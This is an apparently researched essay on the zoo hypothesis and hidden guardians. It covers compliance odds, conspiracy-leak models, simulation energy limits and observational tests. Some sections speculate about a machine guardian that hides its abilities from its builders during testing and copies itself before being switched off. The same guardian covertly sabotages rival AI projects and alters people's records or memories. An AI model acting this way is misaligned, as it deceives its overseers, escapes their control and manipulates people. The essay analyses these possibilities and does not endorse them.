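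Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the mistake of taking an explanation that could be true of one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species throughout the Galaxy's history. Their examples include aliens who do not care to travel, who become absorbed in computer simulations, or who keep immature species out of an interstellar club.

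Small chances that a civilization will later change its mind also add up. Suppose 100 civilizations all comply at first, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the rule in any century. Over a million years there are a million such chances, and the probability that every civilization keeps complying is again about 0.37. If watchers had to hide only for the few thousand years in which humans could notice them, there would be far fewer chances for a change of policy.

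The charge of fallacy is strongest against the idea that many species arrived at the same restraint separately. It is weaker against a rule that one civilization spread or enforced, which would explain the uniformity. A defender of the zoo hypothesis could also say that only two or three civilizations have ever been able to reach us. If three civilizations each comply with probability 0.99, the probability that all three comply is 0.97. Wright and colleagues reply that this amounts to admitting that intelligent life is rare, which was Hart's original conclusion.

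Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) face the same tension in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo …*. After reviewing proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox, they conclude that extraterrestrial civilizations are either rare or hiding, a choice that they call "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing" and that Crawford later restated. Their argument against the alternatives is statistical. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, they reason that civilizations must vary in traits such as their tendency to destroy themselves or to colonize. The more civilizations there have been, the more of them will have been unusually durable or expansive, and we should have noticed those.

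That reasoning also counts against the zoo hypothesis, since a large population of civilizations should include some that are unusually inclined to communicate. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch acknowledge that all these independently evolved civilizations would have to agree on the rules, possibly for billions of years. In his 2026 paper, Crawford goes further and says that the zoo hypothesis appears incompatible with civilizations being common. This makes it an awkward explanation of the silence, because people turn to it in order to believe in a well-populated galaxy, but it is most credible in a nearly empty one. The hypothesis loses much less as a model of a concealed protector, because a protector could act alone.

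### From contact to compliance

These models measure whether a norm could have reached a civilization in time, not whether the civilization would follow it, and none of them simulates a decision about the Earth. A society can reject a rule it grew up with, and it may keep quiet for its own reasons without ever having heard the rule. Silence is therefore possible even in a galaxy of separate cliques, and a single connected club would not guarantee it.

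Forgan acknowledges that his toy model omits much else. Stars drift relative to one another, so cliques that began far apart can mingle. Customs change, and a clique that once took its treaties seriously may drop them as new members join or conditions worsen. Cliques that meet might negotiate a common policy or agree to differ. His figures describe the diversity that civilizations start with, before any diplomacy.

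He allows that the Earth may lie in the territory of one cautious clique, but the clique's neighbors would be free to ignore the ban. Stars also orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so our closest neighbors change over time, according to Centauri Dreams. If the ban were only local, the Sun would eventually pass near a civilization that had never agreed to it. Fogg's interdict has the same problem, because it works only if all the settlers of the Galaxy honor it.

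Forgan concludes that if a uniform policy exists, somebody most likely imposed it by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of much of the galactic community. The science-fiction writer James Cambias, quoted in Centauri Dreams, observes that anyone who closes a region of the Galaxy to others must tell them, and that shooting at arriving starships is a clumsy way to do it because they may shoot back. A warning can travel no faster than light, so a newcomer could act before hearing of the ban.

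Punishing a civilization for contacting Earth would come too late to keep the secret. Nothing can overtake a radio signal, so an enforcer that learned of the breach only when the signal passed could not stop humans from receiving it. The enforcer would have to be stationed in advance near every possible sender, or around the Earth with some way to block incoming signals. A power that could do this would not need the other civilizations to agree, and would be closer to a singleton than to the leader of a group.

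## Whether a single guardian avoids the compliance problem

The natural reply to the models of galactic clubs and cliques is that a single power needs no treaty if it controls everyone who could reveal its existence. If each civilization has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, a secret shared by a hundred of them will probably get out, while a secret held by one has only a 1% chance of getting out.

A lone protector also has a smaller secret to keep. The zoo hypothesis fails as soon as anyone contacts us, but a protector stays hidden until someone reveals that particular protector, and most of the galaxy may never have heard of it. A greeting from another star, for example, need not reveal a protector much closer to us.

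### What counts as a singleton

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify.

He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He extrapolates from the way humans have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection might help a central power to form, though cryptography could make it harder. A singleton could also form more quickly if one group got far ahead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology and used its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Once formed, a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if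 its security technology could suppress every challenge from within.

The historical trend is weak evidence for the final step, because even the largest nations and alliances have had rivals. The argument from a technological lead is better, since it requires only that one group get far enough ahead once, and it would apply to aliens as well as to us.

But Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include groups that still face the compliance problem. It also covers a world whose advanced cultures have all come to share the same values, and one where everyone follows a moral code that favors those who follow it. A successful galactic club would therefore be a singleton, and we would still have to explain how its members came to agree. The reply works only for a guardian that decides as a single agent.

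### Holding to one policy

A single agent still has to comply with its own policy year after year. Suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance of giving up hiding in any million years. The Earth is 4,500 million years old, so the chance that the policy has lasted that long is 0.999 to the 4,500th power, or about 1 percent. If the risk is ten times smaller, the chance rises to 64 percent.

A guardian that has needed to hide only while humans could notice it is far more likely to have kept to its policy. At the original rate, it has about a one in a million chance of giving up within a thousand years. A much less steady guardian, with a 0.1 percent chance of changing its policy each century, would have a 95 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million.

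Nobody knows the true rate, and it need not be constant. If there is a 10 percent chance that a machine can fix its policy permanently, and otherwise the 0.1 percent rate applies, its chance of lasting 4.5 billion years is about 11 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of perfect stability. The evidence for such stability is thin. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* discusses the idea that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years. It lists this idea among the weakest points of its author's own essay series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

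Bostrom's reasons for expecting stability are also reasons to expect the same ruler to stay in power, not the same policy. A ruler that nobody can challenge can change its mind, and it has less to fear from being discovered than a weaker one would.

A better argument for a lasting policy starts from the agent's goals. *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI* (Dhillon, 2025), a thought experiment about a machine with general intelligence, draws on the idea that a capable agent will protect its goals from change, because an agent with different goals would not achieve the present ones. But a protector presumably hides as a means to an end. A machine whose goal has always been human flourishing might hide for 300 years and then conclude, with that goal unchanged, that people would flourish more if they knew about it.

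### Distance and copies

A guardian may also have many parts, such as a thousand identical copies. If the copies all face the same question with the same information, they will give the same answer, so the chance that all of them keep quiet is the same as the chance that one does. With separate civilizations, those chances multiply. Because the copies share the same flaws, an argument that persuades one to speak would persuade them all, but this is no worse than having a single copy, since it takes only one to reveal the secret.

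Copies with different experiences can come to disagree, and distance limits how quickly they can correct each other. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a guardian confined to the Earth and its surroundings could compare all its copies every few seconds and repair any that had diverged. Two copies on opposite sides of the Galaxy would need about 200,000 years to exchange a question and answer. In the meantime, each would have to act on its own judgment, much like the separate cliques in Forgan's models.

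A small guardian can stay unified more easily than a widely spread one, but it is less able to control possible rivals. Bostrom notes that a world government would not count as a singleton if alien civilizations were within reach of the Earth. A machine that ruled the Earth from orbit could likewise be perfectly unified and still have neighbors it did not control.

### Human accomplices

An alien that only watches needs no human help, but a machine on Earth might need people to order its parts and keep its power on. Dhillon imagines a machine that hides from hostile aliens by passing off its growth as human progress. Its spaceships and data centers appear to be the projects of scientists, entrepreneurs and governments, which makes humanity "both cover and collaboration partner". A machine hiding from the public could use the same cover, but anyone who knew about the machine could reveal it.

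Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long people can keep such secrets. If N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any year, the chance L that it is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year, and it serves as the model's yearly leak rate. For small groups and low risks, L is roughly N × p × t. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming each had a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it did.

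| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, at most 125 people can keep a secret for a century with less than a 5 percent risk of exposure. At the FBI rate, the limit is two people.

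A guardian could manage with fewer helpers but might need them for longer. If it always has ten and replaces each one who dies, the model gives a 4 percent chance of exposure over a thousand years at the lowest rate and 91 percent at the highest. The estimate is therefore of little use unless we know which rate is closer to the truth.

Critics doubt all of Grimes's leak rates. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which would make the rates too high, and nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes counted whole workforces as conspirators, which would make the rates too low. The NSA figure, for example, includes everyone from the director to the janitor. If only 300 people there knew about the surveillance, the leak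 rate per person was a hundred times higher than Grimes estimated. Nobody can say which of the two errors is larger.

The model also had a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when conspirators died off, the model's probability that the secret had already come out eventually fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time, which left the results for a constant number of conspirators unchanged.

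Another oddity, which affects only very large groups, is that the model's results depend on the unit of time. Because φ can never exceed 1, the model allows at most one expected leak per unit, however many people know. Counting in years, Grimes found that a conspiracy of 714,000 people could last 3.17 years before its chance of exposure passed 95 percent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks and almost the same leak rate, and there a conspiracy of about 887,000 people lasts only 45 weeks, mostly because of the change of unit.

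Hagen's objection that matters most for a guardian is that a leak may not expose anything, whereas Grimes assumed that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had proof. A woman who announced that she worked for a hidden superintelligence would have a much harder time than Klein, and the superintelligence could avoid ever giving her a document.

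The guardian could also avoid telling a helper whom she worked for. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith's remark that people can take part in a conspiracy without realizing it, and someone who believes she is maintaining an ordinary data center has no secret to give away. She might still notice something odd. Dentith also points out that outsiders exposed all three of Grimes's cases. The FBI whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, had not taken part in the fraud he found in his own laboratory. A guardian would therefore have to worry about curious colleagues as well as disloyal helpers.

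### What the builders know

An alien watcher may have arrived before humans existed, in which case nobody on Earth has ever known about it, and it only has to avoid giving people evidence. If the watcher is instead a machine that people built, its makers knew about it from the first day. They also had colleagues, employers and suppliers, and they left records.

The makers might agree to keep the secret. If they live for another 35 years on average and never tell anyone new, Grimes's approach suggests that about 360 of them could keep it until they die with a 5 percent risk of exposure. At the FBI rate, only six could. Some risk would remain after the last engineer died, because a box of design notes could expose the machine a century later. Robbins asks why dying should stop someone from being the source of a leak, since lost papers often turn up in attics.

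Alternatively, the makers might know about the machine without knowing what it can do. It might have concealed its abilities during testing, or copied itself elsewhere before they switched it off. The makers would then have no secret to keep, and could sincerely tell anyone who asked that the project had failed. But the machine would have to deceive them before it had much power, when they could still inspect it and a mistake could get it destroyed. An alien with a million years' head start would not have to deceive us while it was still weak.

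If neither happened, the machine would have to interfere on a large scale to make people forget, destroying records and discrediting or altering the memories of those who knew.

A machine guardian could not have been hiding since before people built computers, so it has had to maintain its policy for decades at most. That makes its history easier to explain than an ancient alien guardian's, though how it began is much harder to explain.

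### Stopping a rival

A single guardian has to prevent rivals from emerging. In Bostrom's scenario, the leader uses its superiority "to prevent other agencies from catching up". Suppose a hidden guardian only watches, and humans are about to build a machine as capable as the guardian. If the guardian does nothing, the new machine may find it and tell everyone. Even if the machine agrees to keep quiet, concealment now depends on the choices of two parties, so the compliance problem returns.

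The guardian could announce a ban on such machines, but that would reveal its existence. It could instead sabotage each attempt. If such projects normally succeed half the time, the chance that twenty independent projects would all fail is about one in a million, so the pattern would be easy to notice. But engineers would probably first conclude that they had overestimated their chances, and the guardian could encourage that belief by making every failure look technical. It could leave even less of a trace by acting decades earlier, when a lost grant or a discouraging teacher might be enough to redirect a whole line of research.

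All of these methods except the open ban are covert steering. Even a guardian that interferes as little as Tegmark's gatekeeper cannot do nothing.

Rivals from elsewhere are harder to stop. A guardian near the Earth sees a civilization a thousand light-years away as it was a thousand years ago, and any response takes at least another thousand years to get there. Dhillon argues that a machine could never safely assume that it was the supreme intelligence in existence, because it could not test the assumption. If so, a guardian may dominate the Earth indefinitely without knowing whether it is a singleton.

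A lone guardian, which does not need a hundred independent civilizations to agree, avoids the part of the compliance problem that depends on numbers. It still faces the problem of control, because it can leave human affairs alone only while nobody on Earth is close to building its equal. After that it must interfere, accept that it may be found, or hope that the new entity also prefers to hide.

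## What it would cost to maintain a false picture of the world

A guardian that only hides can leave the rest of the world as it is, but the designers of Baxter's planetarium also have to supply the empty sky that humans see and keep it convincing as telescopes improve. Information requires a minimum amount of energy, so physicists can estimate how large a deception a civilization could sustain with the energy it has.

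### Perfect and partial planetaria

Baxter based his estimates on a perfect simulation, one that people inside couldn't distinguish from reality by any conceivable test. A partial simulation only has to pass the tests people actually carry out.

In his book *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens … Where Is Everybody?* (2015), which reports Baxter's results, the physicist Stephen Webb notes that planetaria could also differ in how much they replace. In the mildest kind, the Earth and every place humans have visited are real, and only the stars and galaxies are fake. Webb compares this to the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives in a fake town under a painted dome. In a stronger kind, the people are real but some or all of the objects around them are not. In the most extreme, the designers feed a whole universe into one person's mind. A protector would presumably prefer the mildest kind,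 since it wants real people to protect.

### From mass to bits to energy

A perfect simulation has to include every detail that any future experiment could reach, so its price depends on how much detail a region of space can hold. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that there is a limit. For a region of radius R that contains a mass M, the information I in bits is at most

I = 2πcMR / (ħ ln 2) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴³ × M × R

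with M in kilograms and R in meters. Here c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A hydrogen atom can hold about a million bits, and a human body about 10⁴⁵.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and a radius of about 6.4 × 10⁶ meters. Multiplying these gives 3.8 × 10³¹, and multiplying again by 2.5 × 10⁴³ gives about 10⁷⁵ bits.

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Even at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, erasing 10⁷⁵ bits would take about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules. That is some 50 billion times the energy released by converting the Earth's entire mass, so building a real Earth would take less energy than faking one at this level of detail.

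### What each type of civilization could fake

In 1964 the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they control. The table lists the power of each type, from Universe Today, alongside Baxter's results as Webb reports them. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometers.

| Type | Energy source | Power in watts | Largest perfect simulation |
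|---|---|---|---|
| I | A planet | 4 × 10¹² | About 10,000 km² of the Earth's surface, to a height of about 1 km |
| II | A star | 4 × 10²⁶ | Enough to fool Columbus, but perhaps not Captain Cook |
| III | A galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | A sphere with a radius of about 100 AU |

A Type I civilization could perfectly copy only ten thousand square kilometers, roughly the area of Lebanon, so it could not have produced a perfect copy of ancient Sumer. It might have managed a partial copy by taking shortcuts. Webb suggests leaving out everything more than 200 meters underground, since no Sumerian was likely to dig that deep. This kind of shortcut fails when someone goes where the designers did not expect, as a villager does in the *Star Trek* episode "Homeward".

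Baxter cannot have based the energy requirements of these simulations on the full Bekenstein limit. Simulating one Earth at that limit would take a Type III civilization's entire power supply for about 20 million years, and a sphere 100 AU in radius would take far longer. Webb mentions that natural objects seem to hold far less information than the limit allows, and Baxter's figures make more sense if the simulations do too. The air in the Type I block, for example, holds roughly 10⁴⁰ bits if we count only the arrangement and motion of its molecules. A Type I civilization working at room temperature could supply the energy to process that much information in about two months. If Baxter calculated this way, his perfect simulation is perfect down to molecules, and an experiment that probed much finer detail might expose it.

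### The Voyager test

When Baxter published his paper, no working spacecraft had traveled 100 AU from the Sun. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has since gone well beyond that. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives November 18, 2026, as the date it would be one light-day (25.9 billion kilometers, or about 173 AU) from Earth. Its twin, Voyager 2, is on a different path and was 136 AU away in 2024, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 and Voyager 2*.

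While writing his book in June 2014, when Voyager 1 was at 127 AU, Webb had already concluded that we do not live in a perfect simulation. His conclusion follows only if the designers are subject to our physics and can use no more than one galaxy's energy. Baxter's estimate also has to be fairly accurate, because 173 AU is less than twice his limit and rough calculations can easily be wrong by more than that. If all these conditions hold, no perfect fake encloses everything that humans and their machines have reached.

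A partial fake could still extend that far. Nobody traveled with Voyager, so the designers could stop simulating space at 100 AU and send Earth the radio signal a real spacecraft would send. That signal has recently become very easy to imitate. On November 14 the mission team learned that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data (NASA, *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day*, 2026). It was still broadcasting a carrier signal, but with nothing encoded in it (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). The test still holds because the spacecraft had already been returning data from beyond 100 AU for years.

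Baxter also estimated that a Type III civilization could contain present-day humanity in a perfect simulation, but that no conceivable machine could contain "a coherent human culture spanning ~100 light years". At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere that wide holds about 2,000 stars. Its mass is hundreds of times that of the solar system, and its radius is more than 30,000 times Baxter's 100 AU. The Bekenstein limit depends on mass times radius, so it is more than ten million times higher for this sphere. Coherence presumably matters too, because if colonies never compared observations, the designers could give each one a separate sky without making the skies agree.

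Designers who foresaw this would have a reason to keep humans at home. Universe Today suggests they could build obstacles into the simulated physics, such as Earth's high escape velocity and the speed-of-light limit. To protect the display, they would then be limiting what people can do.

### The cost of a simulated Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) made similar calculations for a related idea, Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a computer simulation. He first ruled out a full simulation of the visible universe, because the universe does not contain enough energy to store it. He then considered the Earth alone.

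At full resolution, down to the Planck length of about 10⁻³³ centimeters, he gets 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits. To load that much data, the designers would have to convert a star cluster about 330,000 times as massive as the Sun into energy. Each step of the simulation would then take roughly the same amount of energy again. After about a million steps, they would have used the equivalent of the Milky Way.

Vazza next worked out how coarse a simulated Earth could be without contradicting existing experiments. Earthquake waves reveal details of about 100 kilometers near the Earth's core, but he sets the limit using neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter and can pass through the whole planet. Detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. A particle's wavelength shortens as its energy rises, and at this energy it is about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimeters. Vazza argues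 that a simulation with a coarser grid could not carry such a neutrino through the rock. He therefore multiplies the number of bits by the ratio of the Planck length squared to the wavelength squared, which leaves about 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits.

Storing this data takes surprisingly little energy, as much as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and a black hole a few nanometers across could in principle hold it.

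The difficulty is speed. Light crosses one grid cell in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the computer has to update every bit about 2.4 × 10³¹ times to simulate one second. The fastest computer that physics allows is a black hole. Vazza estimates that this one could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second, depending on its temperature. Each second on Earth would therefore take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to compute. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the faster case, but his figure in seconds equals 1.3 million years.) Splitting the work among more processors does not help, because they share the same energy and each one runs more slowly.

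Simulated people would not notice how slowly the simulation ran, since their thoughts would slow down with everything else. But even in the faster case, simulating the 5,000 years of written history would take more than ten million times the present age of the universe. A guardian that shows a false world to real people has less time, because its computer has to keep up with them.

The result depends heavily on the size of the time step. Vazza considers a case in which the designers could somehow handle neutrinos with steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval measured directly in a laboratory. Simulating one second on Earth would then take at most about three hours and require power comparable to that of a bright quasar. He calls this "astronomically large but not entirely impossible", though he does not see how anyone could feed so much power steadily into a microscopic black hole.

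### Satisfying observers

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point", because a simulation has to include only enough to seem real to the people inside it. Computer games already draw only what a player is looking at, and some create new terrain as the player reaches it. A superintelligent designer could do this far better. It could fill in microscopic details when someone switched on a microscope, and if the observers were simulated too, it could read their minds and prepare what they were about to look at.

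Edge and Brown (2026) make the same objection in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They say that to fake a satellite picture, the designers need to compute only what the satellite will record, not a planet. The same shortcut seems to work for neutrinos, because a designer that can produce the right flash in the detector need not move a particle through 12,000 kilometers of rock.

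Vazza anticipated a version of this. He allows that physics cannot rule out a simulation of a single mind in which everything else is a hallucination. But he argues that if many people share a world, their experiences have to match, which requires a consistent model of that world. Once people start doing experiments, the model soon becomes as demanding as his simulated Earth. Edge and Brown call this an assertion rather than an argument, and they have a point, because he does not show how quickly the demands grow. Vazza (2026) responded on social media that he stood by his result and had tested the versions that physics can test.

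Edge and Brown quote a passage from Bostrom's original 2003 paper that helps show where the disagreement lies. Bostrom wrote that designers could safely leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, but he made an exception for systems that people deliberately build to harness unobserved microscopic events and whose results they can check independently. A neutrino detector fits that description fairly well. The designers would have to get its flashes right, but they might do so without simulating the rest of the planet.

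*Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (Cannon, 2025) questions the energy budget and proposes that a superintelligence could enclose stars to capture their light or extract energy from spinning black holes. That would not be enough for Vazza's real-time simulation, which would use more energy every second than all the stars in the visible universe contain. Cannon's point about reversible computing is better, because a computer that rarely erases anything can avoid much of the heat that Vazza counts. It would still be too slow, because the energy it contains limits its speed, however little it wastes.

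The designers might also live under different physics. Vazza tried a million random combinations of six physical constants and found some that would let a civilization run his coarse simulation of Earth in real time on about the power of one nuclear reactor, though the constants had to differ from ours by many orders of magnitude. He concedes that if the laws themselves are different, nobody inside the simulation could work out what resources it requires, just as a thinking character in *Pac-Man* could not discover gravity. Baxter's and Vazza's limits therefore apply best to a guardian that lives in the same universe as the people it deceives.

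### Keeping the records consistent

Designers who fake only what people observe save an enormous amount of computing, but they have to keep all the observations consistent. Suppose they want to hide a star because aliens have built something conspicuous around it. They must remove it from images in visible light, infrared and radio waves, and from photographic plates archived a century ago. If the star has a companion, astronomers may notice that the companion is circling something invisible.

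If n independent records bear on the same question, people can compare them in n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each comparison has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the fake.

| Records | Pairs to compare | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | practically certain |

Ten times as many records make about a hundred times as many pairs. This increase somewhat exaggerates the danger, because many pairs are unrelated and two images from the same faulty telescope are not independent. But the designers cannot tell in advance which comparisons people will make. An astronomer in 2026 can check a photographic plate from 1900 against data from an instrument that nobody had imagined when the plate was exposed.

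The designers could avoid comparing pairs by deriving every record from a single model of the world. A thousand records would then take a thousand calculations and would agree automatically. But the model would have to be detailed enough to cover anything people might ask, which pushes the resources needed toward Vazza's estimate. Improvising each answer would take much less computing, but the designers would have to check the thousandth record against the other 999. They could combine the two by modeling the objects that people study closely and improvising the rest. The resources needed would then depend on how much people investigate and would rise as science advanced.

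Bostrom thinks designers could also repair mistakes afterward, by editing the memory of anyone who noticed something odd or by rerunning the simulation from a saved point. Rerunning it removes every trace of the mistake at once. Editing memories is harder, because a physicist who sees an impossible result writes it in a notebook, saves the data and emails a colleague, and the designers have to find all of these records. A guardian of real people on a real planet has no saved point to return to. It would have to alter brains and break into laboratories, which would be substantial interference in human affairs.

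### Hiding one agent

If a concealed protector is a machine at the edge of the solar system, or a program running in ordinary data centers, it has to hide only its own traces. It does not need to fake the sky, or work to keep true records consistent, because they already agree with one another.

Suppose that 3 of 1,000 records show signs of the guardian, and the guardian alters only those three. Comparing two records can expose the guardian only if at least one of them has been altered. That is true of 2,994 pairs, compared with 499,500 if all the records were false. If each of these comparisons has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the guardian, the total risk falls from 39 percent to 0.3 percent. A guardian that has left no traces doesn't need to alter any records.

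Acting in the world usually leaves traces. The guardian that killed an infected bat in its cave would leave very few, since nobody was studying that bat. If it instead helped the virologist by slipping a forged sample into her freezer, the sample would need a label, an entry in the freezer inventory, a courier's receipt and a matching entry in the log of the laboratory it supposedly came from. A technician there would also have to remember packing it. Those five items form ten pairs, and the two items in each pair would have to be consistent. Because the vaccine made the virologist famous, historians might well investigate the sample's origin.

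The guardian could avoid most of this work by causing a real event instead of forging the evidence for one. If it distracts a courier so that he delivers a genuine sample to the wrong building, the label, the receipt and the technician's memory are all accurate. People are wrong only about why the courier was distracted, and there may be no record of the cause.

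## What observation can show about a watcher that hides

A guardian that only watches has no need to falsify records, so comparing them will not expose it. Astronomers can report finding no sign of such a being, but they would report the same if it did not exist.

### What silence does to the odds

Bayes's theorem gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence under the first hypothesis ÷ chance of it under the second)

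If hidden watchers and an empty galaxy would both certainly produce silence, the fraction is 1 and silence doesn't change the odds between them. Silence does count against a third possibility, that others exist and don't try to hide. The starting probabilities in this table are invented, and so is the 20 percent chance that we would have missed civilizations that don't hide.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
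|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else exists | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| Others exist and hide perfectly | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| Others exist and do not hide | 50% | 20% | 17% |

Silence raises the probability of hidden watchers from 10 to 17 percent, so in one sense it is evidence for them. But it raises the probability of an empty galaxy by the same proportion, so an empty galaxy is still four times as likely.

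More listening has the same effect. Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard* describes a completed radio search of more than 70,000 stars and planetary systems. The search software flagged 100 million candidate signals, and all of them came from phones, satellites, aircraft or other human equipment. That result lowers the 20 percent in the last row. The difference is split between the first two rows, and their ratio stays at four to one.

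The ratio does change if the watchers might slip up. A hundred civilizations that each have a 99 percent chance of keeping quiet would all stay quiet only 37 percent of the time, so silence raises the odds of an empty galaxy from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1. A defender of the zoo hypothesis can avoid this by supposing that the watchers never slip up, but that is a stronger claim and should start with a lower probability.

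Astronomers would have evidence for hidden watchers if they found something that is more likely to turn up if watchers exist than if they don't. Suppose a search has a 5 percent chance of finding an alien artifact if there are watchers, and a 0.01 percent chance of a false find if there are none, because someone may mistake human litter for alien technology. If the odds that watchers exist start at 1 to 4, an apparent find would multiply them by 500, raising them to 125 to 1. Finding nothing would multiply them by only 0.95, lowering them to about 1 to 4.2. A search like this could therefore provide strong evidence for watchers but only very weak evidence against them.

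### Inviting an answer

In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, the biologist João Pedro de Magalhães suggested broadcasting an invitation on ordinary television and radio to give the watchers a reason to break their silence. The watchers presumably monitor these signals already, so the message would not reveal the Earth to anyone new. It would acknowledge the zoo hypothesis, ask for help in surviving, and suggest that the watchers reply on the same frequencies. He ruled out AM radio because it does not normally escape the ionosphere.

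De Magalhães set up a website where people could help draft the message. There seems to be no published record that the broadcast took place, and nobody has reported a reply.

He thought a reply unlikely and gave three possible explanations for silence: nobody is listening, the watchers missed the message, or they received it and ignored it. If watchers would have a 2 percent chance of answering, silence would multiply the odds that they exist by 0.98. Repeating the invitation ten times would provide less evidence than ten independent tests, because watchers with a firm rule against replying would ignore all ten. A genuine reply would settle whether the watchers exist, but it would also end their concealment.

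Until now, any watchers have merely stayed out of human affairs. If we broadcast a request for help and they stayed silent, they would be refusing it, and De Magalhães thought that this would require some justification if we ever met them.

Allen Tough had earlier put an invitation to extraterrestrials on a website. De Magalhães doubted that aliens could read it, because they would need a connection to a computer on Earth. A guardian that was a program in a data center would not have that difficulty.

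In 2017, METI International used a Norwegian antenna to send a message to a star system 12 light-years away, from which no reply could arrive before 2041. According to the SETI Institute, METI International's president, Douglas Vakoch, has cited the zoo hypothesis as a possible justification for such messages, since a zoo animal that suddenly addressed its visitors might get a response. *Testing the Zoo Hypothesis through Active SETI* proposes a long series of transmissions, each with a date when the first answer could arrive, and annual celebrations to remind later generations to listen. Silence on those dates would fit an uninhabited system as well as one whose inhabitants chose not to reply.

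### Dust that a quarantine could not keep out

Crawford looks for evidence that watchers could not hide. Any society that works in space produces debris, and starlight slowly pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Watchers could avoid leaving equipment near the Earth and disguise much of their activity as natural, but they might have no means of stopping this dust from drifting in, even if they had kept other civilizations away from the Earth for billions of years. The Ukrainian astronomer Alexey Arkhipov suggested in the 1990s that some of it may have settled on the Moon, which has no weather to destroy it.

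Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, calculate what a search of lunar soil could reveal. They consider grains about 0.3 micrometers in radius, which only stars brighter than the Sun can blow away. Most would strike the Moon too fast to survive, since tiny particles largely melt or vaporize at more than about 5 kilometers per second. But the pressure of sunlight slows a few of them enough to arrive in recognizable form.

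If scientists examined every grain in a cubic meter of soil and found nothing artificial, they could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that each suitable star has on average released more than about a tenth of the Earth's mass in artificial grains. Humans have sent five spacecraft on paths out of the solar system, and their combined mass averages roughly 100 kilograms for each year of spaceflight. A society that kept up this rate for a billion years would fall short of the limit by a factor of about five trillion. The calculation assumes that scientists would recognize every artificial grain. Finding none would therefore be evidence against civilizations that dismantle planets, but not against those that release much less material.

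The same search would be far more sensitive to visitors who deliberately scattered tiny probes over the Moon, though visitors who wanted to stay hidden presumably wouldn't scatter any. If the probes were spread evenly, finding none would rule out an average of more than 0.4 kilograms of them per billion years. But if they were all in one patch of 100 square kilometers, searchers choosing sites at random would need to check about 380,000 sites to have a good chance of finding the patch.

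Nobody has carried out this search. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of lunar material, about a quarter to a third of a cubic meter, and laboratories cannot yet examine a full cubic meter grain by grain. In preparation for such a search, Pinault (2024), in *Searching for extraterrestrial artefacts on the moon and in the solar system*, trained image-recognition software that found 90 percent of the contaminant particles on panels returned from the International Space Station.

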